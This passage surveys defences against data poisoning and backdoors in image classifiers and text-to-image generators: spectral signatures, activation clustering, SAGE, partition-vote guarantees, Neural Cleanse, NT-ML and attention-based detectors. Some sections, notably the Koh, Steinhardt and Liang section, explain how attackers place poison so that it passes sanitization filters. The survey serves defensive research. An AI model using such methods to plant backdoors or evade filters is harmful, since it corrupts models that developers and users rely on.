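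The score for picture $i$ is

$$\tau_i=\big\langle \phi(x_i)-\bar\phi,\;v\big\rangle^2$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the picture's features, $\bar\phi$ is the average for its label and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with small triggers, some only one pixel, to CIFAR-10. In the hardest case they highlight, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%. In most other cases, it missed ten or fewer. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 92–93%.

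The developer has to guess the maximum number of poison samples. The method then discards 1.5 times that number from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the guess is 500, the method removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or about 15% of the training set.

Small doses are harder to detect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison's share of a class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on how much the features of either group vary in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates the groups almost completely if their average features, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$, satisfy

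$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

At a share of 10%, the averages must be about $7.7\sigma$ apart. The Checkerboard attack altered only 0.4% of its target class on CIFAR-10, which raises the required distance to about $39\sigma$. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea but doesn't require guessing how many samples are poisoned. The method trains a network on the untrusted data and records the outputs of its last hidden layer for every training picture. For each label, it reduces these outputs to ten numbers per picture and divides the pictures into two clusters.

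The clustering program always produces two clusters, even when a class is clean, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train another network without the suspicious cluster, then have it classify the pictures in that cluster. The new network should classify most real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but stop signs with a trigger as stop signs. Another test, which needs less computation, compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15.

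With 10% of MNIST poisoned, the clusters separated clean and poisoned pictures with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when the pixels were clustered instead. Giving the detected pictures their correct labels and continuing training repaired a poisoned network. This took 14 passes over the relabeled pictures, while training from scratch needed 80 passes over the full dataset.

Clustering and the retraining test both work less well when the poison's features resemble those of clean pictures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering can fail when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Clean-label attacks are also a problem for the retraining test, because the retrained model should classify an altered cat labelled "cat" as a cat, matching its label.

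*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures defence on correctly labelled poison that didn't show the trigger. Of 800 pictures, 100 were poison. The defender knew which class was poisoned and flagged 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, the filter caught none of the poison, and at best it caught almost half.

### The problem of false alarms

Even an accurate filter mostly discards good pictures when poison is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 pictures are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poison but wrongly flags 1% of the clean pictures:

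$$0.90\times100=90\ \text{poison samples},\qquad 0.01\times999{,}900\approx10{,}000\ \text{clean pictures}$$

Fewer than 1% of the discarded pictures are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of the clean pictures. The filters that Shan and colleagues tested on Nightshade wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures.

A developer might accept these false alarms, since losing 1% of a large training set may hardly affect a model. But the loss is unlikely to be spread evenly, because a filter that looks for unusual pictures may remove many of the few examples of rare subjects. Checking the flagged pictures by hand would mean inspecting about 10,000, and the ten poison samples that the filter missed might still be enough for an attack, as Carlini and Terzis's experiments on CLIP suggest.

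LightShed avoids false alarms by looking for perturbations from known tools, but a filter for unknown attacks can't rely on such a specific pattern.

### SAGE and the price of certainty

A few confirmed poison samples can help a filter find others. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use a verified set of 22 pictures for CIFAR-10: two clean pictures from each of the ten classes, plus two poisoned pictures. These are too few to train a classifier on, so the researchers compare every other training picture with them.

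They first train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate collection, so that similar pictures have similar features. For each picture $i$ in the suspicious training set, they then calculate a weighted share of poison among the verified pictures:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

$G$ is the verified set, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between pictures $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for a clean picture. The scale $\tau$ determines how much the closest matches count. SAGE discards picture $i$ if its score $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and $G$ contains two poison samples and 20 clean pictures. A picture with a similarity of 0.8 to each poison sample and 0.6 to each clean picture scores 0.57, so SAGE discards it. If its similarity to the clean pictures were 0.7, it would score 0.27 and SAGE would keep the picture.

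Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks, feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, with 500 altered pictures in CIFAR-10. On average, it found at least 480 of them and discarded 769 to 995 pictures in total, less than 2% of the training set. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a defence, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials, and feature collision in 15% to 35%.

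The number of poison samples SAGE found is better evidence that it works than the drop in attack success. In one gradient-matching test, another filter removed only 39 of the 500 poison samples, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 5 percentage points with each filter, even though the other filter discarded only about 225 pictures in total. A difference in how the researchers trained the defended and undefended models may have contributed to both drops.

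SAGE was weaker against four clean-label backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more. It found only half of the poison samples in a Bullseye Polytope attack on Tiny ImageNet.

The 22 verified pictures may also be hard to find. At a poisoning rate of 1% of the training set, as in these tests, a developer would have to inspect about 200 random pictures to find two poison samples. At 100 poison samples per million pictures, it would take about 20,000. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poison samples with altered pixels and correct labels. At that miss rate, the 20,000 would rise to about 140,000, and the two samples found might not resemble poison from a different attack.

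The clean pictures are easier to find but have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose these pictures at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE discarded about ten times as many clean training pictures. A training set that covers thousands of subjects would therefore probably need many more verified pictures.

Once someone has found the examples, running the filter takes little computation. Checking 50,000 pictures took 4 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, 600 million would take about a month.

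### Attackers who know the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, argued that researchers had tested filters against attackers who weren't trying to avoid them. They examined five common ways to find suspicious samples:

- measuring the distance from the average of the class;
- measuring that distance only along the line between two class averages;
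- looking for a high training loss;
- looking for features that don't fit the main patterns in the data;
- measuring the distance to the nearest other samples.

The attacker can defeat the last three defences by placing poison samples close together. For example, a filter might flag any sample whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. If the attacker adds six nearly identical samples, each has five very close neighbours and looks more normal than most clean data. The model is also more likely to fit a tight group, which lowers the training loss. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

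Clustering poison samples is less useful against filters that measure distance from a class average, because a small group of samples can't move that average far. For these filters, Koh and colleagues calculated the limits each one would enforce and searched for the most harmful samples within those limits. This is the same two-level problem as in earlier indiscriminate attacks, with the added constraint that the filter must accept every poison sample.

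Koh and colleagues added poison equal to 3% of the clean training data, and the defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The error rate still rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film review classifier. The older attacks they tried didn't get past the defender's filters. These results come from linear text classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Earlier experiments on indiscriminate poisoning suggest that deep image networks may be harder to attack this way. But the filters' weakness isn't specific to text, since image filters use many of the same measures.

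A developer should test a filter against an attacker who knows how it works and has changed the poison to avoid it, as AMP's inventors did in their tests of JPEG compression. The developer should also report how much clean data the filter discards, because a filter can stop almost any attack by discarding most of the training set.

SAGE has not yet passed a test against an attacker who tries to evade it. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poison samples less alike, though this would weaken them somewhat, and leave this for future work. The attacker would not know which pictures the defender had verified, but could vary the poison without knowing.

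### Limiting the influence of each sample

Some training methods reduce the effect of poison without identifying all of it. Tran and colleagues point out that a network trained to resist small perturbations should also resist triggers of the same size. But a trigger that can change a single pixel to any colour far exceeds the usual limit on perturbation size. EPIC, one of the methods in the SAGE comparison, drops pictures during training if their gradients are isolated from the rest. It kept attack success at 15% or less on CIFAR-10 but discarded 18% to 40% of the training set. Other methods protect CLIP by separating pictures from suspicious captions.

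All of these defenses can fail against a new attack. Levine and Feizi (2020) proved in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that a limited number of poison samples, however they are made, can't change some of their method's answers. The method splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every new picture.

Each picture's content determines which part it goes into. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder to choose the part. If the developer assigned pictures in order instead, one extra picture near the start could move all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so the program sorts the pictures in each part and uses a fixed random seed.

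Adding or removing one picture now changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. That vote can move from the leading class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the answer is safe against

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. A tie goes to the class with the lower number in the list of classes, so $t$ is 0 if the leader would win a tie and 1 if it would lose. With 150 votes against 60, up to 45 inserted or removed pictures can't change the answer if ties go to the leader. After 45 lost votes, the score is 105 to 105. If ties go to the runner-up, the guarantee covers 44 changes.

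Altering a picture counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in another part of the training set. A guarantee that holds for up to 45 changes therefore covers up to 22 altered pictures.

Using more parts allows a larger guarantee, up to half of $k$, but leaves each classifier with less training data. In this table, the guarantee is the number of insertions or removals that at least half of the test pictures could withstand and still be classified correctly. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

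| Training set | Parts | Guarantee | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

The vote is much more accurate than a single classifier, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still far below the roughly 95% that an undefended ResNet-18 reaches. Using 250 parts instead of 50 reduces even the guarantee, because the classifiers become too inaccurate to agree.

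A guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered pictures in a training set of 50,000. The Checkerboard attack used 20, so the guarantee does not cover it, although the vote might resist it in practice. The method covers both backdoors and targeted attacks. For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data.

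Levine and Feizi get much better results if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn features from all the pictures, without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, predictions for at least half of the test pictures withstood 392 label flips, and overall accuracy was 89%. This version offers no guarantee against clean-label attacks, because it assumes that the pictures themselves are unaltered.

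*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee against poisoning by using each picture to train several classifiers. The developer still has to run every classifier on every new picture, which would take a lot of computation for a large model.

### How much poison can any learner withstand?

The low numbers on CIFAR-10 may reflect a limit that no method can avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs at least $n$ clean samples to classify a test picture correctly, then with a training set of $N$ samples the largest amount of poison it can tolerate is roughly

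$$\frac{N}{n}$$

up to a constant factor. Suppose only one in every $n$ training samples contains the information needed to classify a particular picture. A set of $N$ samples then contains about $N/n$ useful ones. An attacker who adds the same number of equally convincing samples with a different answer leaves the learner with no way to tell which are right.

If a learner needs 1,000 pictures to classify a certain CIFAR-10 image, the Lethal Dose Conjecture implies that training on all 50,000 would let it withstand about 50 poison samples, up to a constant factor. Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts trains each classifier on 1,000 pictures and can guarantee that its prediction withstands at most 25 changes to the training set. This is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as few pictures as possible. If the conjecture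 is true, developers could improve the guarantee by finding classifiers that need less data, but a better voting method could improve it only by a constant factor.

Researchers have proved the conjecture only for certain simplified learning problems, according to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The paper also explains why the conjecture overestimates how much attacks can lower overall accuracy. The conjectured limit applies to each test picture separately, as if the attacker could choose different poison for each one, but an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poison for all of them.

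### Finding and removing a backdoor after training

A developer who has downloaded a finished classifier may have no training data to filter. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches the model for a trigger instead. For each class $t$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model $f$ assign that class to every picture in a clean set:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

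Here $\Delta$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask that determines which pixels it covers, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the mask small. Getting a model to label every picture "cat" normally means changing a large area of each one. If a small square in one corner is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The search is likely to work less well for a faint pattern that covers the whole picture, because that trigger has no small mask.

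Once developers have an approximate trigger, they can reject inputs that contain it, remove the neurons that respond to it, or train the model to ignore it. But the method needs clean pictures (1,000, according to Han and colleagues). They also cite tests in which five defences that rely on a clean set all failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures is simpler, since it doesn't require finding the trigger. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, in case the trigger uses them. Both can fail against newer backdoors. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, compared them with three more elaborate repairs and their own method on a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. Every repair used a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The table gives results over six attacks:

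| Repair | Average attack success | Worst attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 99.97% | 91.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.2% | 54.4% | 84.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 20.7% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 12.0% | 44.9% | 86.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 11.8% | 53.7% | 88.0% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 16.1% | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| NT-ML | 3.3% | 9.0% | 88.0% |

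Each of the older repairs left at least one attack with a success rate above 40%, so the averages make them look safer than they are. The most difficult attacks were Narcissus and the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues.

NT-ML uses the information a backdoored network still has about the real object. Suppose the network is given an image of a dog with a trigger and assigns a probability of 0.95 to "truck", 0.03 to "dog" and 0.02 in total to the other eight classes. If the training label was "truck", Huo and Wolter leave out that class and rescale the rest, so "dog" gets 0.03/0.05, or 60%. They then train a second network on the rescaled probabilities. This weakens the link between the trigger and the label, but this step alone lowered the average attack success rate by only 16 percentage points.

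The two networks then train on the clean set, where the second learns to match the first one's answers and the first learns to match the second one's internal features. This requires the original training data and control of the training, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model. Huo and Wolter also did not test the repair against poison designed to survive it.

### Detectors for image generators

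A text-to-image model has no fixed list of classes to search for a trigger, but a trigger in the prompt can alter the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "beach" affect different areas. A trigger can dominate the prompt and make the maps for different words unusually alike. *T2IShield* (2024) flags such prompts, then searches for the words responsible by testing smaller and smaller parts of the prompt. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead tracks how the maps change as the model removes noise.

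These detectors look for a trigger that overrides the rest of the prompt. They are less suited to Nightshade, which changes the meaning of an ordinary word. After such an attack, the model might draw a cat for "a dog on a beach" while the maps for "dog" and "beach" look normal. The detectors would also have no unusual prompt to find if a logo appeared without any trigger.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over

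Deep Partition Aggregation takes a majority vote among classifiers, which works because they all output labels from the same short list. This doesn't carry over directly to text-to-image models, because 150 generators given the prompt "dog" would produce 150 different pictures. Averaging the pictures would give a blur, and picking one could mean picking one from a poisoned generator.

A developer could train 50 generators on separate parts of the data and choose one at random for each prompt. Five inserted samples could then affect at most five generators, so at least 90% of images would come from unaffected ones. This guarantee is weak, and each generator would have only a fiftieth of the training data.

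Attacks on generators also tend to use more poison than a vote can withstand. If spoiling an average word in a model trained on 600 million pairs takes about 20,000 samples, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 40,000 votes to be guaranteed safe. That would require at least 40,000 models, each trained on at most 15,000 pairs. Even if the developer reduced each drawing to a yes-or-no question, such as whether it shows a dog, generators trained on so little data would draw badly.

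### Records and legal duties

A record of where each picture came from can help when filters and guarantees aren't enough. If a developer finds one poison sample, they can look for others from the same website, account or upload date, and retrain without that source. This is easier than searching the whole collection for unusual pictures, although an attacker can spread the poison over many sources. Like checksums, such records don't show that the original picture was harmless.

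The European Union's AI Act will legally require some developers to deal with poisoning. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a particular filter or a maximum poisoning rate.

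The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those that identify people from a distance by their faces. Generating images doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.
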